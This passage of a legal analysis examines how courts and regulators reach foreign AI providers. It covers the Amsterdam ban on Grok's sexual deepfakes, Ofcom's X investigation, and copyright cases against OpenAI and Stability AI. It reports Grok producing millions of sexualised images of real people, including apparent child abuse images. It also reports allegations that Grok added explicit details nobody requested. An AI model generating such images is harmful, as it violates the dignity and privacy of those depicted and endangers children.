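For images of real people, Messer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It lets people sue in the member state where they habitually live if a company misuses their data. The rule covers both controllers, which decide why and how to process the data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. X.AI's European privacy policy named X.AI as the controller for residents of the Netherlands, and X's policy named the Irish company as the controller for users living there. The companies' own policies thus linked them to the Netherlands. Clearview's entry in Vermont's register of data brokers was not enough to link it to Vermont, where the court needed evidence that the company had reached into the state.

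Oddly, Messer treated Offlimits as the person whose data the companies had processed, although the GDPR protects living people and Offlimits is a foundation. The best explanation is probably that Offlimits stood in for the residents whose interests it defends. In *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025), a consumer association's case about AI training data, the appeal court in Cologne (OLG Köln) had already based jurisdiction on the claimant's habitual residence.

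The part of the case about child sexual abuse material needed a different legal basis, because a generator can depict children who do not exist without using anyone's data. Offlimits relied on general Dutch law on wrongful conduct. Messer had jurisdiction over the Irish company under Brussels I, because the alleged damage occurred in the Netherlands. For the two American companies, the judge used an article of the Dutch code of civil procedure that lets a court add a defendant to a case it can already hear, if the claims are so closely connected that it is efficient to hear them together. The same article gave the court jurisdiction over X Corp. in the part about real people.

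Both sides had argued on the assumption that Dutch law applied, and Messer treated this as a choice of Dutch law for the claims about wrongful conduct. The judgment records no objection from the companies to the court's jurisdiction. A defendant that contested both points might get a more carefully reasoned ruling.

#### What each company must do

| Company | Sexualised images of real people living in the Netherlands | Images that Dutch law treats as child sexual abuse material, including invented children |
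|---|---|---|
| X.AI (California) | May not generate or distribute them without the person's explicit consent | May not produce, distribute, offer, display or possess them in the Netherlands |
| X Corp. (Texas) | May not offer Grok on X while X.AI breaches this ban | No order |
| X Internet Unlimited Company (Ireland) | May not offer Grok on X while X.AI breaches this ban | May not offer Grok on X while X.AI breaches this ban |

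Each company also has to confirm in writing how it has complied. Each owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it fails to obey, up to €10 million per company and €30 million in all.

The empty cell in the table reflects a limit on the court's power. X Corp. offers no services in the Netherlands. If it spreads images of invented people in other countries, no Dutch resident appears in them and nothing happens on Dutch soil. Messer therefore held that a Dutch court could not judge whether that conduct was lawful. This seems slightly inconsistent with the earlier finding that the connected claims gave the court jurisdiction over X Corp. for both kinds of image. The two are consistent if the court had power over the company as a defendant but not over everything it did abroad.

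### Where the Dutch ban applies

Accounts of the ruling differ on where it applies. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch ban Elon Musk's Grok undressing app over abusive images* (2026) reported a ban on using Grok in this way in the Netherlands, and Sterling's (2026) *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* also described the ban as limited to the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) announced that xAI could no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where victims live. Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, also said the ban applied "everywhere", as quoted in Jahangir's (2026) *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

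For real people, the Amsterdam court's ban depends on where the person in the image lives, regardless of where the user is, where the servers are or where anyone sees the result. If a user in Brazil gets Grok to undress a resident of Utrecht, X.AI is in breach even if the image never reaches the Netherlands. For child sexual abuse material, the ban covers only acts in the Netherlands. The summary at the start of the Dutch text published by Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) gives both limits, as does The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026).

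When dealing with X Corp., Messer explained that the territorial reach was wide because the people shown in such images are harmed where they live, even if the company helps to spread the images outside the Netherlands.

The ban protects only people who live in the Netherlands, however. Offlimits had asked the judge to protect everyone who had not consented, or at least people living in the Netherlands. Messer granted only the narrower request and dismissed the rest, so Offlimits was wrong to announce that it had won all its claims. Han is also slightly inaccurate in calling the protected group "Dutch people", since the ban covers residents of any nationality and excludes Dutch citizens who live abroad.

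According to Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*, Offlimits argued that xAI would in effect have to disable the function worldwide to comply with the Dutch order. That is probably right in practice, because a photograph seldom shows where its subject lives, and xAI can't refuse only the forbidden requests without knowing much more about the people in the pictures. But xAI could also comply by demanding proof of consent, and an American whom Grok undressed in an image could not invoke the Dutch order.

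Reporting the ban as limited to the Netherlands could lead a provider to make an expensive mistake. A geo-block for Dutch users would partly satisfy the ban on child sexual abuse material, but it would not stop a user in Brazil from uploading a photograph of someone in Utrecht.

The orders about X go further still. X Corp. runs the network in the United States, and the order forbids it to offer Grok there while X.AI is in breach. A judge in Amsterdam therefore ruled on a feature that an American company provides to Americans, because of harm to people in the Netherlands. Judge Kennett in Australia had refused to go that far over the video of the bishop's stabbing, but people abroad may have had good reason to watch that video, and it is hard to think of a good reason to view a fake nude of a stranger. The companies also said that they had already restricted the function worldwide, so they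 could hardly argue that a worldwide order would burden them much. Messer remarked that they would owe nothing if this was true.

The order took effect at once. Dutch law gives defendants four weeks to appeal in summary proceedings, but no appeal seems to have been reported. A summary judgment is provisional, so a court hearing the full case could decide differently.

The penalties would be easiest to collect from the Irish company, because courts elsewhere in the EU enforce such penalties once the Dutch court has fixed the final amount. Collection in the United States is less certain, because it is debatable whether the rule against collecting foreign penalties applies to penalties owed to a private foundation when nobody sought compensation.

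### What residence adds for the doctor

In the Amsterdam ruling, the victim's residence helped decide which court could hear the case under the GDPR, and it also defined whom the order protects. Residence suits AI outputs better than language for both purposes, because where a victim lives does not depend on the language the user types or where the provider's customers are.

The doctor would still have trouble using the GDPR against the American video company, because the GDPR applies to companies outside the EU mainly when they serve or monitor people there. X.AI served the Netherlands and had a European privacy policy, while the video company blocked Dutch users and may never have written such a policy.

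X Corp.'s position is closer to the video company's, since neither offers services in the Netherlands. Messer could make an order against X Corp. because the court already had jurisdiction over two connected companies. The doctor might try the same route by suing the platform that carried the repost, which does have Dutch users, and adding the video company as a second defendant. But a Dutch judge might well find the link between those defendants too weak. X Corp., X.AI and the Irish company faced identical claims and ran closely linked services, whereas the platform in the doctor's case has no connection with the tool, and the doctor would be accusing one company of carrying the video and the other of making it possible.

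### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, the Labour member of parliament for Lowestoft, publicly condemned Grok's sexualised images in early January 2026. Within days, users were prompting Grok to make such images and a video of her. She sued X.AI LLC in the High Court in June. *Who answers for AI*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls her case the first English claim believed to concern intimate deepfakes made without consent.

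Asato alleges misuse of private information and breaches of UK data protection law. She is suing xAI, which builds Grok, rather than the Irish company that runs X in Britain, and her main complaint is about how xAI designed, trained and instructed the system. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the claim cites Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The prompt allegedly placed no restrictions on adult sexual content and included an instruction to assume that users meant well. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* reports that, according to Asato, it also included an instruction to refuse help with crime.

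She wants damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court tell a controller what to do to obey the law. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and take permanent technical measures to stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. She set out these details on 28 July.

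Such an order would also operate worldwide, since it would have to stop requests from users in any country. It would avoid the difficulty xAI faces in the Netherlands, because xAI would have to recognise one named person and would not need to know where she lives. But software that recognises Asato in an uploaded photograph may need some record of her face, which would be in tension with her demand that xAI delete images of her.

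English judges usually have to give permission before a claimant can serve a claim on a defendant abroad. The claimant must show that there is a serious issue to try, that the case fits one of a list of connections with England, and that England is the proper place to hear it. Damage suffered in England can be such a connection. In 2015, in *Vidal-Hall v Google*, the Court of Appeal confirmed that people in England could rely on it to sue Google, a US company, in the English courts for misuse of private information.

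A judge normally gives permission after hearing only the claimant, and the defendant can then ask the court to cancel it. Two American defendants tried this in an unrelated business dispute, covered in Solicitors Journal's *Tanner Courrier v HKA Global*. They failed, even though the claimant had not told the court about a relevant decision in Delaware.

No English court is reported to have ruled on whether xAI could be served in the United States, and none may need to. The company, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), filed its defence on 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports arguments about liability but none about jurisdiction. Under English procedure, a defendant that answers a claim without contesting jurisdiction in time is treated as having accepted it. The London case will therefore probably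 not settle which links with England are enough to give its courts jurisdiction.

The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable people would see that the remaining images were artificial and implausible, so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. This defence would be of little use in the doctor's case, because the confession to fraud does harm by looking real. No judge had ruled on the claim when the defence became public in November.

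### Who made the image

In all three cases the company could say that a user asked for the output. The Hamburg judges found xAI responsible because it ran the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there. They saw no reason for readers to discount a statement because an AI wrote it. They thought people would trust Grok more because users are told that its answers rest on facts.

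That reasoning depends on xAI having published the answer. If Grok had given the same false answer in a private chat and the user had copied it onto X, xAI would not have presented it to the public. Campact could then have sued the user, but it would have needed another argument against xAI. The doctor is in the same position, because the Brazilian user or the stranger put the video online, not the provider.

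In Amsterdam the companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge, Messer, did not decide who the author was, but called X.AI an "internet intermediary with control over the functionalities of Grok" and held that it was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images. A court can order a company to prevent something without finding it liable for what already happened. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, therefore reads the ruling as requiring X and X.AI to prevent unlawful outputs even though users type the prompts.

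"Intermediary" is an odd term for a company whose own system generated the picture, because lawyers normally use it for businesses that carry other people's material. Jahangir makes this point by comparing the case with *Russmedia*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2025. An anonymous user had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, and that the rules protecting online hosts did not excuse it from its duties under the GDPR. Jahangir's comparison suggests that a company that generated such material should not have fewer duties than one that only hosted it.

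*Russmedia* is also useful against redistribution. Other websites had copied the advertisement in that case, and the Court required operators to take security measures against the copying of advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life. A false confession to fraud might not count as sensitive in that sense, although the GDPR separately gives some protection to data about criminal offences.

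Asato claims that xAI built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own and published the results from an account it controls. Her filing also alleges that the video contains elements that no user requested. xAI answers that it did not determine the content of the prompts. Both accounts could be true, and data protection law allows two parties to be controllers of the same data. The user decides whom to depict, and the company decides how the system turns a request into a picture.

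xAI has also taken the user's responsibility into court itself. In July it sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. A company can consistently sue its user and still be liable to a victim, much as a newspaper can blame its source and lose a libel case.

If Asato wins because Grok added details nobody requested, the doctor could point to anything the video tool added unasked, such as the voice, the office and the exact words of the confession. The company would reply that the video showed what the user had asked for, a false confession by a real doctor.

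## Regulators and Grok: the platform that spreads and the tool that makes

Offlimits went to court in Amsterdam because it thought the regulators were too slow. Several had been at work since early January 2026, some looking at X, the platform that spread the sexualised images, and others at xAI, whose tool made them. The laws that apply to the two companies differ a good deal.

### How many images there were

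The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Grok posted them on X within nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated a higher figure, three million, from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It sorted the sample with the help of AI, counted 12,995 images as sexualised and scaled the result up.

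The Center's figure includes men and children. Its definition was broad enough to count images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Neither figure is therefore a count of illegal images.

The estimate for children, about 23,000 images, needs the most care. It is half a percent of the total, so it must rest on roughly 100 pictures in the sample. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" that many images of child sexual abuse, but the true number could be higher or lower.

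Both counts cover only X. People also use Grok through its own app, where nobody else sees the results, so outsiders can't sample them. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the app reportedly kept undressing real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom (2026) says it contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and, on 12 January, opened a formal investigation into X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company.

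The Online Safety Act 2023 requires a platform to assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content on it, and to reassess that risk before significantly changing the service. The platform must also take proportionate steps to keep people in the UK from seeing the worst material, including intimate images shared without consent, and remove such material quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom judges whether the platform's systems are good enough, but does not order the removal of particular posts. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to make internet providers block the site in the UK.

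Ofcom says the Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. X could therefore comply by hiding a fake nude from British visitors and leaving it visible everywhere else. A woman in Leeds with relatives in Dublin might find that a poor remedy, because they could still see the image. The Amsterdam order, by contrast, protects Dutch residents wherever the images appear.

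### When a foreign service has links with the UK

The Act applies to a foreign platform or search engine that has "links with the United Kingdom". Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) stresses that it makes no difference where in the world the service is based. Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the three kinds of link, any one of which is enough:

- The service has a significant number of users in the UK.
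- The UK is one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use the service, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its user-generated or search content exposes people there to a material risk of significant harm.

The second link is the familiar targeting test. The first depends on how many British users a service has, whatever the company intended, but the Act does not say how many are significant. Ofcom relied on 4chan's own audience figures when it claimed authority over that site. X has so many British users that there is little doubt it qualifies.

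The third link applies when people in Britain can use a service and it poses a risk of serious harm. It could cover a small forum whose operators never had Britain in mind. This goes further than *Pammer*, where it was not enough that Austrians could open a website, though *Pammer* was about which court could hear a consumer's claim, not a regulator's powers. A service that effectively blocks British users should escape all three links, because it has no British users or market and people there can't ordinarily use it.

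### Why the standalone app was different

On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images. In that statement, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot escapes the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

1. People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
2. It does not search several websites or databases when it answers.
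3. It cannot generate pornographic content.

None of these conditions concerns territory. xAI is an American company, but Ofcom was already demanding answers from it about the risks of its service. The Act was hard to apply because Parliament wrote it for platforms where users share material, for search engines and for publishers of pornography, and making a picture for one person in a private chat doesn't fit any of these categories well.

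A chatbot that fails one of the conditions is still only partly covered. According to Ofcom, images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. If they are pornographic, the company must use effective age checks to keep children out. Ofcom was therefore still considering a case about xAI's age checks, although it could not act on the illegal images themselves. It had earlier fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks.

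CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) concludes that xAI's Grok falls outside the Act and Ofcom's jurisdiction. This conclusion is too broad, since Ofcom had ruled out only the part about creating illegal images.

A company's duties under the Act can therefore depend on whether the user shares the picture. If a user makes a fake nude in the app and keeps it, xAI has no duty under the Act to prevent it, although from 6 February the user commits an offence by creating it. If the user posts the picture on X, X must treat it like one drawn by a person, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* confirms.

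The position is less clear when the @grok account posts the picture itself. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* notes doubt about whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls triggers the safety duties. The Act can treat a bot as a user, but not if the platform's provider, or someone acting on its behalf, controls the bot. X might therefore argue that Grok's posts are not user-generated content because it controls Grok. That claim would be awkward for X in the data protection cases, where control brings responsibility.

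### Ofcom's update of 14 October

Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still reach some pornography behind X's age checks. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom dropped the duties to protect children from the case for now, without finding that X had complied with them.

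Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content, the part of the case that concerns Grok's images. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice, in which it tells a company what it thinks the company did wrong. It promised another update before the end of the year.

### What other authorities relied on

| Authority | Law | Company addressed | Link to the territory | Result |
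|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | X's Irish company | Users in the UK | Investigation open, narrowed in October |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | X and xAI | Personal data of people in the UK | Investigation opened 3 February |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X's Irish company | Users in the EU | Case opened 26 January, still open in December |
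| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | X's Irish company | Company's seat in Dublin | Inquiry opened in February |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National rules on online content | Providers of Grok | People there could open the service | Blocked in January, restored within weeks |
| California's attorney general | State law on deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | xAI | Company's head office | Cease-and-desist letter in January |

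The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based, if the provider has an establishment in the EU, has a significant number of users there or targets a member state. Under its preamble, a service is not covered just because people in the EU can access it, so on paper the British law reaches further. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. Each year they must assess the serious risks from their service and its related systems, and then reduce them.

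The Commission can thus examine Grok as a risk of X without having to treat the chatbot as a platform. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could not avoid responsibility for an AI tool by leaving it out of its risk reports. The argument wouldn't cover a tool unconnected to a large platform, such as the one that made the doctor's video.

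Data protection law let the British authorities examine Grok's maker, xAI, as well as the platform. The Information Commissioner's investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok, and will consider whether the companies handled personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful images. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data whether or not anybody shares an image made from it, so it matters much less whether the image stays in a private chat or is posted publicly. British data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, as xAI does.

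Ireland's regulator has the simplest link to X, whose European company is in Dublin. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases, so the Irish inquiry also covers people in other EU countries, such as the Netherlands and Poland. California's link to xAI is equally simple, because the company has its head office there.

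Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, without waiting for an investigation to finish. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X Corp. and xAI, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. Malaysia restored access later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, after the companies had promised safeguards. A state can block a service using only its power over domestic internet providers, but a national block, like a geo-block, does not stop requests from abroad.

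### Is the platform the easiest party to regulate?

A platform seems the obvious target because it usually has users and advertisers in the regulator's country, and the regulator doesn't have to find out who made a picture or where. Ofcom took only a week to open its case against X.

X has also made several concessions. Besides the age checks, it made commitments to Ofcom in May, unrelated to Grok, about hate and terrorist posts. According to Ofcom (2026), X agreed to targets for reviewing reported posts quickly and to withhold in the UK any accounts run by banned terrorist organisations. By October it had met the speed targets, but Ofcom still had concerns (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

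Penalties have met more resistance. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). That case is not about Grok, but a fine over Grok could meet the same resistance. A small site such as 4chan can simply refuse to pay.

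Grok is also an unusually favourable example, because X could restrict the image feature in January only as a result of a company in the same group supplying it. The platform in the doctor's case can delete the video but cannot control what the tool makes next. Even X's restriction left the standalone app working. According to The News International, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said that the people in them had not consented.

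The claim is therefore right about what people in a country see, since the platform can hide or delete a picture no matter who made it, but wrong about preventing the picture from being made. The authorities with power over xAI, which did not include Ofcom, were better placed to do that.

### Britain extends its rules to the maker

The British government announced in February that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content. The House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, voted on 18 March to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the government preferred to extend the regulator's powers.

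The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. It requires companies to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a report and to block re-uploads, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The second duty targets redistribution, though it would not cover a false confession to fraud. The Act also makes it a crime to make or supply nudification tools. It lets ministers change the Online Safety Act for any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* points out.

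On 8 December 2026 the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use that power. It plans to create a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The plan covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their systems are to generate illegal material and then reduce that likelihood, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

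The new rules would probably close the gap that Ofcom ran into with xAI, which has British users. They may not help a woman in Leeds if someone in Brazil digitally undresses her with a tool that blocks British users. If ministers keep the present test for links with the UK, such a tool would not meet it, and Ofcom could act only once the picture reached a platform that British people use.

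## Work done abroad, effects at home: OpenAI, Getty and Clearview

Offlimits and Campact objected to Grok's output, but a provider does much of its work before any output exists, often in a single country. It gathers text or images, usually with crawlers (programs that visit websites and copy what they find). Then it trains a model on them, adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. People in other countries who object to that work have to show that their own country's law covers it.

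This is hardest for copyright owners, because copyright is territorial. Canada's Copyright Act governs copying in Canada, so American law governs the copying of a Canadian newspaper in Texas. If courts apply this rule strictly, a provider can choose the copyright law that governs its training by choosing where to rent computers. Publishers in Canada and India and a picture agency in England have run into this problem. Data protection regulators have a rule that reaches further across borders, and Britain's regulator has used it against Clearview.

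### The publishers' case in Ontario

In 2024 a group of Canadian news organisations, including the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued the OpenAI group in Ontario. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train ChatGPT, got around technical protections on their websites, broke the sites' terms of use and profited unjustly. According to Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, OpenAI answered that it is not located in Ontario, does no business there, and did its crawling and training elsewhere. It wanted an American court to hear the dispute.

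Justice Kimmel ruled on 7 November 2025. The test was the list of connections that the Supreme Court of Canada drew up in 2012, to which courts have since added a fifth. An Ontario court presumes that it can hear a case if any one of these is present:

- The defendant lives or has its seat in the province.
- The defendant carries on business there.
- The wrong happened there.
- Someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.
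- Property related to the claim is there.

The defendant can still show that the connection is too weak to matter. At this stage the publishers needed only a "good arguable case", which is a low standard, but they had to meet it for each company separately. Kimmel released four of the OpenAI companies from the case and kept six in it. Some of the six seem to have been kept because they allegedly profited from what their subsidiaries did in Ontario.

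Kimmel found the second, third and fourth connections. In deciding that OpenAI does business in Ontario, she relied on its online activities. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), a note by the publishers' lawyers, Lenczner Slaght, lists these activities. OpenAI's crawlers collect data from websites in Canada, and the company develops its models with that data and with prompts from people in Ontario. It also advertises to customers in the province and signs contracts with them. The precedent was the Equustek litigation, best known for its worldwide order against Google. The courts in that case had found that Google did business in British Columbia without staff or servers there, partly because its crawler gathered information in the province.

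Advertising and sales are ordinary evidence of business in a place. A crawler is more unusual evidence, because it connects a company with the places its material comes from, whether or not it has customers there. The company that made the false video of the Dutch doctor blocks Dutch users, but that doesn't stop its own crawler from reading a Dutch hospital's website. Kimmel didn't have to decide whether crawling alone would be enough, since OpenAI also had customers in Ontario.

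For the third connection, she applied *SOCAN*, a Supreme Court case about music on the internet, under which Canadian copyright law can cover a transmission that begins or ends in Canada. She found it arguable that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario by scraping sites hosted there, sending the data abroad and selling Canadians products built with it. The contracts were the terms of use on the publishers' websites, which OpenAI had arguably accepted by visiting the sites.

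Finally, Kimmel saw no reason to send the case to the United States. In her view the legal system works better if Canadian authors can bring claims under Canadian law at home, provided the court has power over the defendants.

### Sookman's objections and the appeal

All this concerned only whether the court could hear the case. OpenAI had not asked the court to rule that the Copyright Act does not cover what it did, but it can still do so. It can also argue that copyright law displaces the contract and unjust enrichment claims.

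The Canadian lawyer Sookman thinks Kimmel overlooked several precedents. The Supreme Court said in 2015 and again in 2021 that carrying on business in a province requires a physical presence, not just a virtual one. Kimmel's defenders can answer that this rule comes from a 2012 judgment that expressly left open whether online sales could count as presence. The gap in her reasoning is still awkward, because nearly everything she relied on was virtual.

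His objection to her use of *SOCAN* is more damaging. That case was about the right to communicate a work to the public. According to Sookman, federal courts have since refused to apply it to the right to make copies, which depends only on where the copy is fixed in material form. A copy OpenAI made in the United States would then be outside Canadian law, even if the original was on a server in Toronto. Because training consists largely of making and using such copies, this would remove most of the copyright claim about training.

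Sookman also doubts that the terms of use bind OpenAI. Kimmel did not examine whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the terms, how prominent they were, or how a program that visits a page can accept them on its owner's behalf. In 2016 the Federal Court refused to hold the reader of a paywalled news service to terms that the publisher had not brought to the subscriber's attention. The publishers would have a stronger case if their sites also carried instructions not to crawl them.

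The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The news agency is one of the publishers suing OpenAI.

Eleven days later, Canada's Federal Court made a ruling that should worry them. Justice Gagné struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta over the training of its Llama models, because the copying and training had taken place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

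The two Canadian rulings are compatible. The Ontario judges decided that they may hear the publishers' case, and Gagné decided that the Copyright Act does not cover training abroad. Ontario courts don't have to follow the Federal Court, but if they do, the publishers will lose their main claim after spending two years establishing that the court can hear it. They would still have their terms-of-use claim, which does not depend on where OpenAI kept its copies, and perhaps a claim about what ChatGPT shows to people in Canada.

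### One continuous process in Delhi

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, alleging that OpenAI had copied and stored its articles for training and that ChatGPT reproduced its reporting or wrongly attributed things to ANI. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction.

OpenAI had argued that Indian copyright law did not apply to the training of its models because it took place in the United States. Bansal agreed that the Indian statute has no effect abroad but applied it anyway. LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* explains that he treated the training on ANI's articles and the resulting outputs as one continuous process. ANI's main place of business was in India and people there could read the outputs, so the process as a whole had a sufficient link to the country.

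OpenAI still won on both of ANI's claims. Indian law allows fair dealing with a work for private use, including research, and Bansal held that training a model could count as research. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, traces that broad reading to *CCH*, a 2004 judgment in which the Supreme Court of Canada treated such exceptions as users' rights and accepted that research can be commercial.

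The second claim failed because OpenAI had trained the models named in the suit, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before ANI published the articles it used as evidence. ANI had shown the court ChatGPT answers that were nearly identical to those articles, but ChatGPT had probably looked the articles up on ANI's website while answering, a technique called retrieval. Bansal did not decide whether displaying a publisher's article in this way infringes a separate right to communicate it to the public, because ANI had not properly raised the point.

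The finding about retrieval is hard to reconcile with the finding about jurisdiction. If ChatGPT took its answers from the live website, those answers did not result from training on the articles in question, so they can't be the last step of a process that began with training. ANI could still argue that other answers draw on what the models learned from its older work, but its examples did not show that. Bansal could have applied Indian law to answers that people read in India and left the American training to American law. LiveLaw's commentary also criticises the ruling for conflating training and output when it dealt with jurisdiction.

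If other courts adopted this theory, offering a model in a country would bring its training under that country's copyright law. A provider that trained one model and offered it in a hundred countries would have to comply with all of their laws, which in practice would mean following the strictest. OpenAI's position also has a drawback, since an Indian publisher would have to sue in America over material taken from an Indian website for a product sold to Indians.

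OpenAI is challenging part of a ruling it won. In a filing of 21 November 2026, it asked the Delhi High Court to overturn the finding that Indian law applies, arguing that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright and that the training took place entirely outside India. ANI replied that training starts with taking content from its website in India. Reuters, which owns 26% of ANI, reported these arguments in *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The appeal was due to be heard on 5 December.

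OpenAI has good reason to contest the jurisdiction finding. Bansal's view of the research exception is provisional, and ANI can bring more evidence at trial. If the exception were ultimately rejected and the jurisdiction finding stood, OpenAI would have to justify its American training under Indian copyright law without its best defence.

### Getty and the model that crossed the border

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI, alleging that the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Stability is a London company, so nobody disputed that the English High Court could hear the case, but territorial limits still eliminated most of it.

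English copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. In 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, let the claim about training go to trial in case evidence emerged that some of the work had happened in Britain. No such evidence emerged. By trial Getty had accepted this and dropped the claim, along with a related claim about its database rights, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. In Ontario, Kimmel had to decide whether she had power over American companies, whereas Smith clearly had power over a London company but had no British copying to judge.

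Getty also dropped its claim that some outputs copied its photographs. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* says it did so after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced those outputs. This claim was much more closely tied to Britain than the training claim, because users could generate the pictures there. English courts have therefore still not ruled on whether an AI picture made in Britain can infringe the copyright in a photograph used to train the model abroad.

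When Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025, the remaining copyright claim rested on an old rule about imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by bringing an "infringing copy" into the country for business purposes, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Parliament had things like pirated books and records in mind. The rule lets an English court judge foreign copying by English law without claiming to govern what people do abroad, because the infringing act is the import.

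Getty argued that the model itself was such an article, since people in Britain could download it. Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file qualifies. But Stable Diffusion's weights never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy, however Stability had made it (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). That finding may not hold for every model. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics closely enough to contain copies of them.

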